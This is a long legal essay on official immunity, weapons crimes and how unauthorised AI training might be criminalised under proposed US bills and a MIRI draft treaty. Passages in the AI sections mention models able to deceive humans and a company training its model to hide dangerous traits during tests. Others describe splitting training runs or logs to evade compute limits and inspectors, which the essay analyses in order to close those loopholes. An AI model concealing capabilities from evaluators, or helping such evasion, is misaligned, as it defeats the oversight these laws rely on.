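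Other evidence for the exceptions is weaker. Grossman Guiloff cites convictions such as that of Ousman Sonko, a former Gambian interior minister whom a Swiss court sentenced to 20 years. But according to Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026), Commission member Mathias Forteau noted that the report left out whether the home states in such cases had claimed immunity. If they hadn't, a conviction is little evidence that a claim would have failed.

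The Commission usually works by consensus, but it voted on the list on 28 April 2026, with 23 members in favour, 4 against and 3 abstaining. Fedorov, Santalova and Buyankin, assistants to the Russian member, Evgeny Zagaynov, describe the debate in *The 77th Session of the International Law Commission*. Zagaynov opposed the exceptions. By his count, 54 national delegations had commented on the list at the UN, and only 8 called it existing law, while 15 said it was not.

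The International Law Commission adopted all 17 articles on 15 May, and the list is now Article 6, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). It finished the commentaries in July. The articles are not binding, and the UN General Assembly has to decide what to do with them. Fedorov and colleagues expected the Assembly to take note of the text and leave a treaty for later.

This dispute makes little difference to a scientist in a forbidden weapons or AI programme, because the list would not include his offence even if every government accepted it.

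### Samantar and Halkbank

American courts give considerable weight to the executive branch's view on whether a foreign official has immunity. Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former prime minister and defence minister of Somalia, was living in Virginia when Somalis sued him over torture and killings by forces he had commanded. He claimed immunity under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, which protects foreign states from many lawsuits. In *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act does not cover individual officials. Their immunity depends on older judge-made law, under which courts traditionally give weight to the State Department's views.

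The department then advised against immunity, partly because Somalia had no recognised government that could claim it for Samantar. He accepted liability, and a judge awarded the victims $21 million in 2012. In a criminal case the executive itself brings the charges, so it is even less likely to support a foreign official's claim to immunity.

The Halkbank case tested whether a state-owned company is immune from criminal prosecution. In October 2019, federal prosecutors charged the bank, which is majority-owned by the Turkish government, with helping Iran move about $20 billion in restricted funds. The Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the 1976 Act gives no immunity from criminal prosecution. It sent the case back to an appeals court to consider the judge-made rules, and that court held in 2024 that those rules did not protect the bank either, because the charges concerned commercial activity.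 In October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

Halkbank lost its legal argument but escaped punishment through diplomacy. In March 2026 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement that barred transactions benefiting Iran and required a compliance monitor. Cyprus Mail's *Turkey’s Halkbank settles US criminal case over Iran sanctions violations* (2026) reported that the bank did not have to pay anything. According to Banking Dive, the Justice Department told the judge that Turkey had helped negotiate the Gaza ceasefire and the release of hostages.

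Judge Richard Berman questioned the terms at a hearing that week, after a group representing American victims of terrorism complained about them (Bloomberg Law's *US Deal With Halkbank Questioned by Judge, Terror Victim Group* (2026)). In June prosecutors asked him to dismiss the charges permanently, again citing foreign policy (Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026)). He agreed on 17 June, after the monitor found no violations (Reuters' *Judge formally ends US prosecution of Turkey’s Halkbank after Trump deal* (2026)).

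US agents arrested Mehmet Hakan Atilla, a deputy general manager of the bank, while he was visiting New York in 2017. A jury convicted him in January 2018, and he received 32 months in prison. Three months after he returned home in 2019, the Turkish government made him head of the Istanbul stock exchange.

### Why prosecutors charge spies and hackers

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, including the nuclear firm Westinghouse. Prosecutors said the men had acted as state officials. None of the five has appeared in an American court. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer arrested in Belgium, did stand trial and was convicted despite his government position.

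Prosecutors can argue that functional immunity does not cover crimes committed on the prosecuting state's own territory. The Commission's 2017 commentary gave murder, espionage, sabotage and kidnapping as examples, and Grossman Guiloff wanted the final commentary to make the point clearer. Russia opposes the main list but supports this exception for officials who enter a country without its consent.

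Two Italian cases show how much immunity depends on where the act took place. In 2008 Italy's highest criminal court granted immunity to Mario Lozano, an American soldier who had shot an Italian intelligence officer at a checkpoint in Baghdad. A year later, a Milan court convicted 23 Americans, nearly all of them CIA officers, of kidnapping an Egyptian cleric in that city. In 2011 the English High Court also denied immunity to Khurts Bat, a Mongolian security official wanted in Germany over a kidnapping there. Bernabei treats the ruling as a landmark. A hacker working from Shanghai is a harder case because only the effects of his work reach American soil. Russia's version of the exception would not cover him because he never entered the United States.

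Claiming immunity also has a drawback for the hacker's government. The International Court of Justice said in 2008 that a state that claims immunity for its official takes responsibility for what he did. According to Fife, the Commission considered putting this in the draft articles but left it to the commentary. China called the charges against Xu Yanjun fabricated, so it could hardly also argue that he had stolen the secrets on its behalf.

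Charges can also serve as a warning even when no trial follows, as they did with the metals trader Karl Lee. In October 2024 the US announced charges against an Iranian brigadier general that included murder-for-hire and sanctions evasion. Neither offense is on the Commission's list.

Both main arguments against immunity are much weaker when a state laboratory trains a forbidden model at home. The engineers act on their own country's territory, and their government may be proud of the programme and ready to take responsibility for it. A chip buyer the same government sends to California is far easier to prosecute.

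### Superior orders

The defence of superior orders concerns whether a person is guilty, whereas immunity determines whether a court may try him at all. An order can support his claim to immunity by showing that he acted for the state, but the defence can still fail because the order does not show that he was right to obey.

Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried the Nazi leaders in 1945 and 1946, following orders was not a defence, though it could reduce the sentence. The judges added that the test was whether a "moral choice" had been possible.

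The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. Under Article 33, an order from a government or a superior excuses a defendant only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. An Israeli court gave the best-known description of such an order in 1958, when it said that the order's illegality should fly above it like a black flag. The case concerned border police who had killed dozens of villagers at Kafr Qasim.

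American military tribunals at Nuremberg later applied these ideas to industrial managers. The directors of the chemical company IG Farben said that the Nazi state had forced them to use slave labour. The judges accepted this defence for most of them, because refusing the government's labour quotas was dangerous, but convicted five who had gone beyond what the state required. Several of the five had helped to build the company's plant at Auschwitz. The tribunal convicted 13 of the 23 defendants on at least one charge, and the longest sentence was eight years. One judge, Paul Hebert, disagreed and would have held all the directors responsible for the slave labour.

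The judges in the trial of the steel and arms maker Krupp were stricter. They found that the managers had actively sought forced labourers, and that the fear of losing a job or a factory did not excuse them. They convicted eleven of the twelve defendants. They sentenced Alfried Krupp to twelve years in prison and confiscated his property, but the American high commissioner freed him in 1951 and returned his property.

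Both tribunals acquitted every manager of planning or waging aggressive war. The companies had armed Germany, but the tribunals required proof that the managers knew of the government's plans for aggression and took part in them. These acquittals are the closer precedent for an AI engineer, whose work would be lawful if not for the prohibition.

### Could an engineer plead orders?

Suppose an agreement bans unlicensed training above 10^26 FLOP, and a ministry orders an engineer at a state laboratory to start a run five times that size. If he is told the run is licensed, he would have a good defence under a rule like Article 33. He probably has a duty to obey as a civil servant, and nothing about the run looks illegal, because the software and chips would be the same with or without a licence.

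His position changes if the ministry tells him there is no licence and asks him to split the computer logs so that inspectors see five smaller runs. He then knows the order is unlawful, so he fails the second condition even if he has a duty to obey. He would also be guilty under the Nuremberg rule, though the judge could shorten his sentence.

The treaty could rule out the defence of superior orders without punishing engineers who were deceived. If the offence requires knowledge that the run is unlicensed, a deceived engineer is innocent without needing that defence. An engineer who knows but obeys because officials threaten him could plead duress instead. The Rome Statute limits duress to threats of death or serious injury, so the threat of dismissal would not be enough.

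### Trial at home, or a waiver in advance

An official has no immunity under international law in his own country's courts. Prosecutors there have the best access to witnesses and to the orders. A home trial could work well against a laboratory director who broke the limit without his government's knowledge. A trial is much less likely if the government gave the order, and Pakistan pardoned A.Q. Khan without trying him.

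Even independent prosecutors may be unable to convict an official whom the government protects. In the Milan kidnapping case, an Italian appeal court sentenced the country's former military intelligence chief, Nicolò Pollari, to ten years. The Italian government insisted that the evidence was a state secret, the Constitutional Court sided with the government, and the conviction was overturned in 2014.

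States could waive functional immunity in advance in the agreement. Vague wording would be risky, as Augusto Pinochet's extradition case showed. The Convention against Torture does not mention immunity, but it defines torture as a crime involving public officials. Most of the British judges in the case concluded that a former head of state could not claim immunity for torture. Lord Goff dissented because he thought a state could give up immunity only in express terms.

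| Clause | What members would agree | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Current and former officials have no functional immunity for this offence in other members' courts | The Pinochet ruling, but in express words |
| Who is covered | The waiver includes state-owned laboratories' staff and contractors | The Commission's broad definition of an official |
| Orders | A government's order is no defence but may reduce the sentence | Nuremberg charter |
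| Home trial first | The official's state may take over the case within a fixed time; the other court may resume it if nothing happens | The Commission's draft Article 14 |
| Serving leaders | Personal immunity stays, but time limits for prosecution stop running until the leader leaves office | French constitution's rule for its president |

A waiver would bind only the states that joined. It should still cover earlier conduct if a state withdraws. Otherwise, a government could order a forbidden run and then leave the agreement to protect its staff.

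Governments with large AI programmes may well refuse the first clause. The United States, China and Russia expressed doubts about the Commission's exceptions, which cover only the gravest crimes. They would probably find the home-trial clause easier to accept, because it lets each of them deal with its own people first. The clause's value would depend on the other court's power to take the case back. Fife reports that some members of the Commission objected even to that, arguing that states do not resume cases in practice.

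## Does any international court or treaty make prohibited weapons work a crime?

Waiving an official's immunity helps only if his work is a crime. Arms control treaties bind states, so a government that builds a forbidden weapon breaches the treaty, but the people who built it may have committed no offence that an international court can try. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and kept using poison gas. The other members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, but the convention gave them no court in which to try the chemists or the pilots.

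Meselson and Robinson (2003), in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons Under International Criminal Law*, argued that biological and chemical weapons always result from decisions by individuals, whether officials, suppliers or scientists. One international court can punish individuals for certain uses of weapons in war, and several treaties require states to pass criminal laws of their own.

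### What the International Criminal Court can try

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. The Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) lists several weapons offences among the war crimes, and each begins with the word "employing". They cover poison, poison gas, expanding bullets, biological weapons, weapons whose fragments X-rays can't detect, and lasers designed to blind. Nuclear weapons are not on the list. A scientist who stockpiles nerve agent does not break these rules unless somebody uses it in an armed conflict.

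One clause of the statute allows members to add other indiscriminate or needlessly cruel weapons in an annex, but they have never written one. Even if they listed an AI weapon there, the statute would still not cover building it.

The crime of aggression comes closer, because it covers planning and preparation. But it applies only to people who can direct a state's political or military action, and only when the state uses armed force in clear violation of the UN Charter. An engineer rarely has that power, and a government that builds a weapon but never attacks anyone has not committed aggression.

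Suppliers can be accomplices to crimes that the International Criminal Court can try, but Article 25 of its statute requires that a person who provides the means do so "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A trader who sells chemicals to a government purely for money could argue that he had no such purpose, even if he knew the government would use them for murder.

### Whom the court can reach

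The International Criminal Court normally has jurisdiction only if the crime took place in a member state or the accused is a citizen of one. A non-member can accept its jurisdiction for a particular crime, and the UN Security Council can refer any situation to it. The United States and China, which have the largest AI industries, are not members, and both can veto a referral. China and Russia vetoed the referral of Syria in May 2014. The court must also leave a case to national authorities who are genuinely dealing with it.

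An American who commits a war crime in a member state can still face trial at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and the US government strongly objects. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a campaign against the court that included pressing members to leave. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reported that five states had announced their withdrawal within a year: Venezuela, Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Chad. Chad's announcement came four days after an American official had asked it to reconsider its membership. Most members have resisted the pressure. Later, in September, only Naoero, the Pacific island state long known as Nauru, answered President Trump's call to leave, according to Reuters' *Only Naoero heeds Trump’s call to abandon ICC as world leaders rally* (2026).

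The United States announced sanctions against the International Criminal Court in October. On 7 December the court's 125 members unanimously agreed terms for talks with Washington, which they hoped would soften or delay the sanctions (van den Berg, 2026, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*). They met in The Hague instead of New York because the United States had already sanctioned senior court officials, including the court's president, and restricted some delegates' visas (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Governing Under Siege*). While members are trying to limit US sanctions, they are unlikely to extend the court's jurisdiction to a new crime that would mainly concern American and Chinese companies.

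### Treaties that require national crimes

Most of the law against individual weapons makers is national law that states have promised to pass. The table lists the main sources of those promises.

| Instrument | What states must prohibit or punish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article IV | Biological weapons work on their territory, by any necessary measures | Any express duty to use criminal law |
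| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article VII | Everything the convention forbids to states, by criminal law, on their territory or by their citizens anywhere | Foreigners who acted abroad |
| Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004) | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work by non-state actors | People acting under a state's lawful authority |
| Nuclear terrorism convention (2005) | Possessing radioactive material or a nuclear device in order to kill, injure or do serious damage; using or threatening to use one | Official activities of a state's military forces; the legality of states' own nuclear weapons |
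| Protocol to the maritime safety convention (2005) | Knowingly shipping such weapons, or certain goods and software for making them | Official activities of military forces; nuclear transfers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows |
| Beijing Convention on civil aviation (2010) | Knowingly carrying the same things by air | Official activities of military forces; transport consistent with a member's non-proliferation treaties |

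The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological weapons, points out in its *Commentary to the Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* that neither of the two weapons conventions has any rules on extradition. Neither convention requires a member to try a foreigner who used these weapons elsewhere and then turned up on its territory.

Resolution 1540 is unusual because the Security Council imposed it on every UN member without requiring them to sign it. It requires states to have "appropriate effective laws" against anyone who makes, acquires or moves these weapons, or who helps or finances such work. It allows either civil or criminal penalties for breaches of export controls.

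The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority. A.Q. Khan ran a government laboratory, but if Pakistan is right that it never approved his foreign sales, he would count as a non-state actor when he made them, unlike the engineers who built Pakistan's own bomb.

The three later treaties also require a state to try a suspect found on its territory or extradite him to a state that will. The maritime protocol comes closest to punishing the supply of weapons technology. Today it would cover the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China* if the person who shipped them knew what they were for. It also covers software that significantly helps someone design one of these weapons, if the shipper intends that use. An AI model on a disk in a ship's hold might therefore be covered, but the same file sent over the internet would not.

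All three treaties exclude the official activities of a state's military forces where other international law governs those activities. The exclusion extends to civilians who support those forces under their formal command, so it can protect a weapons scientist. It may not protect scientists at a purely civilian agency, but the nuclear terrorism convention would still rarely apply to them because it requires an intention to cause harm.

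### Suppliers convicted after the weapons were used

Once somebody has used a forbidden weapon, its suppliers can be guilty of helping to commit a war crime. The main modern example is the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat, who bought the chemical thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and sold it to Iraq through companies in several countries. According to the European Court of Human Rights' decision in *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), he supplied more than 1,100 tons and was Iraq's only source after 1984. Iraq made mustard gas from the chemical and used it against Iranian soldiers and civilians, and against Iraqi Kurds.

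The Dutch appeal court found that van Anraat knew his chemicals were going into mustard gas and that a country fighting a long war would use it, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. The court didn't require proof that he wanted the attacks or that his help was indispensable, only that it made them easier. It upheld his acquittal on the genocide charge because the evidence did not prove that he knew of an intention to destroy the Kurds.

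The appeal court raised Van Anraat's sentence from 15 years to 17, although prosecutors had asked for 15. It wanted to warn traders in weapons materials that they could become involved in the gravest crimes if they weren't more vigilant. The Dutch Supreme Court reduced the sentence to 16 and a half years because the case had taken so long. Van Anraat also argued that Saddam Hussein's immunity should protect him as Saddam's supplier, but he raised the point so late that the European Court of Human Rights excused the Dutch judges for not answering it.

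Knowledge also mattered in a later civil case. Newsday reported that a court in The Hague cleared a company that had sold Iraq another chemical, because the company had not known that Iraq would use it to make mustard gas. A second company had to compensate five Iranian victims after it failed to appear in court.

In 1946 a British military court tried Bruno Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn. Tesch's Hamburg firm had arranged supplies of Zyklon B, a pesticide based on prussic acid and normally used to kill lice and other vermin. The SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the concentration camps, used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. *The Zyklon B Case*, a report by the UN War Crimes Commission, says the judges had to be sure that someone had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that Tesch's firm had supplied it, and that the accused knew it was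 for killing people.

A former bookkeeper testified that he had seen a travel report in which Tesch proposed killing people in the same way as vermin. The prosecution had no such direct evidence against Weinbacher, but argued that he ran the firm for up to 200 days a year, earned commission on its profits and, as a competent manager, must have noticed how much gas was going to Auschwitz. His lawyer replied that killing insects took far more gas than killing people, so the quantity need not have looked suspicious. The court convicted both men, and they were hanged. It acquitted Drosihn, who had a subordinate technical job. The court's legal adviser had told the judges that knowledge alone could not make him guilty if he had no influence over the deliveries.

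A chip seller or AI developer could face a similar charge today if he knowingly supplied an army that used his product to commit war crimes. But a supplier can be convicted as an accomplice only if someone commits the crime. If Iraq had left its mustard gas in storage, van Anraat could not have been guilty of helping with the attacks. This makes accomplice law a poor way to enforce a ban on AI training, which is meant to work before anyone uses the model.

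### The Harvard Sussex draft

The Harvard Sussex Program tried to remove that limit for chemical and biological weapons. It began work in 1996, held workshops with international lawyers, and first published a text in December 1998. Its *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Developing … Biological or Chemical Weapons* would make it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile or transfer such a weapon, even if nobody ever uses it. It would also be a crime to build a factory for such weapons, order or help with the work, or threaten to use the weapons.

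The draft convention rules out official capacity and superior orders as defences, but allows a defence if the accused reasonably believed that the convention did not prohibit his conduct. A member that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite him or submit the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever". Members cannot refuse extradition on the ground that the offence was political. Harvard Sussex Program's *The CBW Conventions Bulletin* (1998) explains that the draft leaves sentencing to each state.

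Two of the drafters' choices would be difficult to copy for AI. They set no minimum quantity, because a producer could stay just below it, and they instead based the test on whether the type and quantity of an agent have a peaceful justification. That test works for a ton of nerve agent, but almost any AI model has peaceful uses, so a training ban probably needs a numerical limit even though developers could stay just below it.

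Like earlier weapons treaties, the drafters also prohibited development but not research. Their commentary quotes a specialist who admitted that this distinction may make no technological sense, and that negotiators use it because they need one inspectors can check. Research and development are even harder to separate in AI, because researchers often test an idea by training a model.

The Netherlands presented the draft to a working group of EU governments in January 2002, and Britain said later that year that it was willing to see the idea pursued. The next step would have been for a group of states to sponsor it at the UN General Assembly, but the draft never became a treaty.

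The most likely obstacle to the proposal is that it would let foreign courts try government officials and scientists, whom Resolution 1540 and the terrorism treaties deliberately exclude. Resolution 1540 also gave governments a faster way to deal with terrorists, their main worry after 2001. The program's commentary correctly objects that the resolution has no rules on jurisdiction, extradition or legal assistance, but governments that wanted to protect their own staff had little reason to add them. Nuclear-armed states may also have disliked the precedent, since a ban on developing one kind of weapon of mass destruction raises the question of why other kinds should be treated differently.

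### Superintelligence as a crime against humanity

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The draft was published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its duties fall mainly on states, which would have to penalise forbidden research under their own laws. However, a note to *Article IX* suggests that members might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth".

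The suggestion is one sentence long, and its drafters say they don't know international law well. It would require amending the Rome Statute, because existing law doesn't cover the conduct.

| What a crime against humanity requires | Forbidden training run |
|---|---|
| A listed act, such as murder, torture or another inhumane act causing great suffering | Training a model does not itself injure anyone |
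| An attack on civilians made up of many such acts, widespread or systematic | No attack has taken place |
| A state's or organisation's policy to commit that attack | A laboratory may plan to build superintelligence without planning to attack anyone |
| Knowledge of the attack, and intent | The developer may believe that the model will be safe |

Even if the model later killed a great many people, the developer would lack the required intent unless he wanted the deaths or knew that they would follow in the ordinary course of events. A developer who went ahead believing there was a 10% chance of catastrophe would generally not meet that test, because the statute generally does not treat taking even a grave risk as intent. Judges could not extend the definition to cover him, because Article 22 requires them to read crimes strictly and forbids reasoning by analogy.

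The best argument for an amendment is that the definition of crimes against humanity has expanded before. The Nuremberg charter did not mention apartheid or enforced disappearance, but the Rome Statute lists both. Using the label would also have a practical benefit, because the International Law Commission includes crimes against humanity among the offences for which officials lose functional immunity. But apartheid and enforced disappearance have victims from the moment they begin. An offence of creating a danger to everyone would be a new kind of crime against humanity, because it could be committed before anyone was harmed. Governments that worry about weakening the term would have good reason to resist it.

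The suggested wording is an even bigger problem. Hardly any developer seeks superintelligence "at the expense of" humanity, and most who seek it say they expect it to benefit people. The treaty draft makes proof easier between states by presuming that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. An ICC prosecutor could not rely on that presumption, because Article 67 of the Rome Statute bars shifting the burden of proof to the accused. An offence of knowingly exceeding a training limit would be much easier to prove, but it would carry less of the stigma that makes the proposal attractive.

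Amending the statute would also have limited effect. A new crime would bind only the members that accepted it. The court could not try the citizens of a member that had refused for that crime, or anyone who committed it on that member's territory. The United States and China would remain outside the court.

### A court, a treaty or matching laws

States that agreed to limit AI training could set up their own court, adopt an extradite-or-prosecute treaty, or promise to pass matching national laws.

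| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New international court | Judges from several countries and one reading of the law | Expensive for a few cases; depends on members to make arrests |
| Extradite-or-prosecute treaty | A suspect has no safe haven in any member state | Local prosecutors may drop the case |
| Matching national laws | Uses existing police and courts | Penalties drift apart; a foreigner who acted abroad may escape |

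Matching national laws are the quickest to adopt, but they are hard to keep consistent. The Harvard Sussex commentary notes that New Zealand alone had a maximum of ten years for biological weapons offences and life imprisonment for similar chemical ones. Matching laws can also leave a gap in jurisdiction. If an engineer breaks the limit in a country outside the agreement and later visits a member state, that state may have no power to try him, because he is not its citizen and did not commit the offence there.

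An extradite-or-prosecute treaty could let a country try a foreign suspect even if his own government had not joined the treaty. That government would probably object that it had never accepted the treaty, much as the United States objects to the ICC. Yet American courts have used the same kind of jurisdiction, for example to convict Fawaz Yunis, a Lebanese man who hijacked a Jordanian airliner in Beirut in 1985.

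The duty can take many years to produce a conviction. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. Belgium had to sue Senegal at the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 2012 that the Convention against Torture obliged Senegal to prosecute or extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016. An AI treaty could shorten such delays by setting deadlines, but it could not force a prosecutor to bring a weak case.

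A new court would be most useful where neither side trusts the other's judges. The Chinese and US governments would each doubt the fairness of trying their own citizens in the other's courts, whether a Chinese engineer in Texas or an American in Shanghai. A panel with judges from both countries and from neutral ones might be more acceptable. But both governments would first have to accept an international court's authority over their own citizens, which neither has done even for genocide.

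## How could unauthorised AI training be made a crime?

A national or international court could try a developer for illegal training only if a law defined the crime. The United States had no such law in December 2026, but two drafts suggest what one might contain. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would create criminal offences directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The agreement would bind governments, and each would then have to set penalties in its own law.

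Neither text is close to taking effect. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats then won the November elections, and *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the bill was gaining support. But if the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Scher concedes that the political will for MIRI's agreement does not yet exist. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel planned a similar bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, but MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that bills without government backing rarely pass.

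### The forbidden act

The American bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It defines this as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a wider definition that covered systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

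The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. After the pause, developers would need a charter from the department. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

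A further ban covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", such as the ability to deceive humans. The libertarian magazine Reason reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal company use. "Develop" applies to the engineer and "fund" to the investor, while "possess" could apply to a safety tester or a storage company that holds a copy of the weights.

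MIRI's draft concentrates on training, which makes the act easier to define. But under a law that punished only training, if an engineer trained a forbidden model and sent the weights to a friend, the friend would commit no crime by keeping them. A national law would probably need a second offence of knowingly acquiring or passing on an illegally trained model, with exceptions for testers and the police.

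### Counting operations

MIRI's draft would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under monitoring. A third text, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require federal testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The table shows how long training takes to reach each threshold if every chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of an Nvidia H100's maximum.

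| Training compute | Where the number appears | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | MIRI draft: monitoring begins | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 | MIRI draft: prohibition begins | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | Risk Evaluation Act: federal testing | 7.9 years | 29 days |

A thousand chips running at this speed do 4 × 10^17 operations a second, so they would reach 10^24 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $1.4 million. A small company could therefore break MIRI's limit within a month. It would need most of a year to reach the number in the American bill, which would give investigators more time to notice.

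A developer can predict the total number of operations before training starts. A common estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, because processing a token takes about two operations per weight and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with 70 billion weights therefore reaches 10^24 operations after about 2.4 trillion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active for each one. By this estimate, the training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is over MIRI's limit but under the American one.

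A compute limit on each training run is easy to evade. Suppose a law prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer stops at 9 × 10^23, saves the model, records the run as finished and starts the next run from the saved model. After ten such runs, the model has been trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit, although no single run has exceeded it. With a thousand chips, he could do this in 260 days.

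An aggregation rule would count all the computing that went into the weights, including earlier runs. Under that rule, the developer breaks the limit about three days into his second run. The EU's AI Act already measures training compute cumulatively, and under its preamble the total includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. The American testing bill would close another loophole by counting both integer and floating-point operations, so switching to integer arithmetic would not lower a developer's count.

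But aggregation can catch innocent people. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's V3 and spends an hour adapting it to answer tax questions has a model trained with more than 10^24 operations. The law could exempt anyone who adds fewer than 10^22 operations, provided it counts the combined additions of people working together.

Banking law offers another approach. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. A similar law would make it a crime for developers to divide a training run to stay below the limit. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose, whereas under an aggregation rule, which counts the parts together, they would only have to prove the total. The total is hard to establish when training is spread over many owners' machines, because each owner may not know what the others contributed.

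### Defining the crime by what a model can do

The argument for the bill's list of precursor traits is that the number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, since a small model trained with better methods may be more capable than a large, older one. The traits include the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify the system's own functions.

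A developer can count a training run's operations in advance, but he often learns what a model can do only by testing it after training. If the crime is developing a model with a listed trait, he may learn only from the test results that he has committed it. A company could also train its model not to display the trait during tests.

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models that people already use. The sponsors said in their announcement that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and can hack into computers, and both abilities are on the list. The constitution forbids Congress to punish people for developing a model before the law existed, but Congress can punish those who keep it afterwards. Developers would therefore need time to secure or modify their existing models. The sponsors want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a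 grace period would fit their plan.

Defendants could also challenge the list as too vague. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too unclear for ordinary people to know what is forbidden, or that leave police and prosecutors to decide. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a clause that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes posing "a serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had no reliable way to decide how much risk was enough. The AI bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, which is at least as open-ended. A court might uphold the specific traits and disregard the general wording, but even the specific traits are open to argument. Almost any programming assistant speeds up AI research a little, and a developer would have to guess how much faster counts as "greatly".

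The law could keep the traits but punish what the developer does after discovering them. He would have to stop training, secure the weights and notify the government within, say, three days of a test showing a listed ability. He would commit the crime only if he knew the result and hid it or carried on training. Prosecutors could prove that with the test report and his messages. But a company could avoid testing to stay ignorant, so the law would also have to require tests during large training runs.

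### Intent, attempts and helpers

Reason reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Including recklessness matters little for a limit on operations, because a developer normally knows how large a training run will be. It matters much more for the precursor traits, because everyone who trains a leading model knows that it may turn out better at hacking than the last one, so nearly every such run could look reckless to a prosecutor. Defence lawyers would answer that recklessness usually requires an unjustified risk, and a jury would then have to decide whether the benefits of a new AI model justified the danger.

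A fairer test for prison would require prosecutors to show that the accused knew the training run would exceed the limit and was unlicensed. Prosecutors could usually prove the first part, because engineers choose the size of the model and its training data, and someone has to pay for the chips.

An offence also has to cover training runs that stop early, since its purpose is to prevent the model from existing. The United States has no general federal law against attempts, so Congress must include them in each statute. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the sponsors wanted to punish anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bans. An attempt normally requires intent and a substantial step towards the crime, even if recklessness is enough for the completed crime. Renting a thousand chips for 300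 days and starting a program set to run for 10^25 operations would probably prove an attempt, but buying the chips alone would not, because a company could use them for many things.

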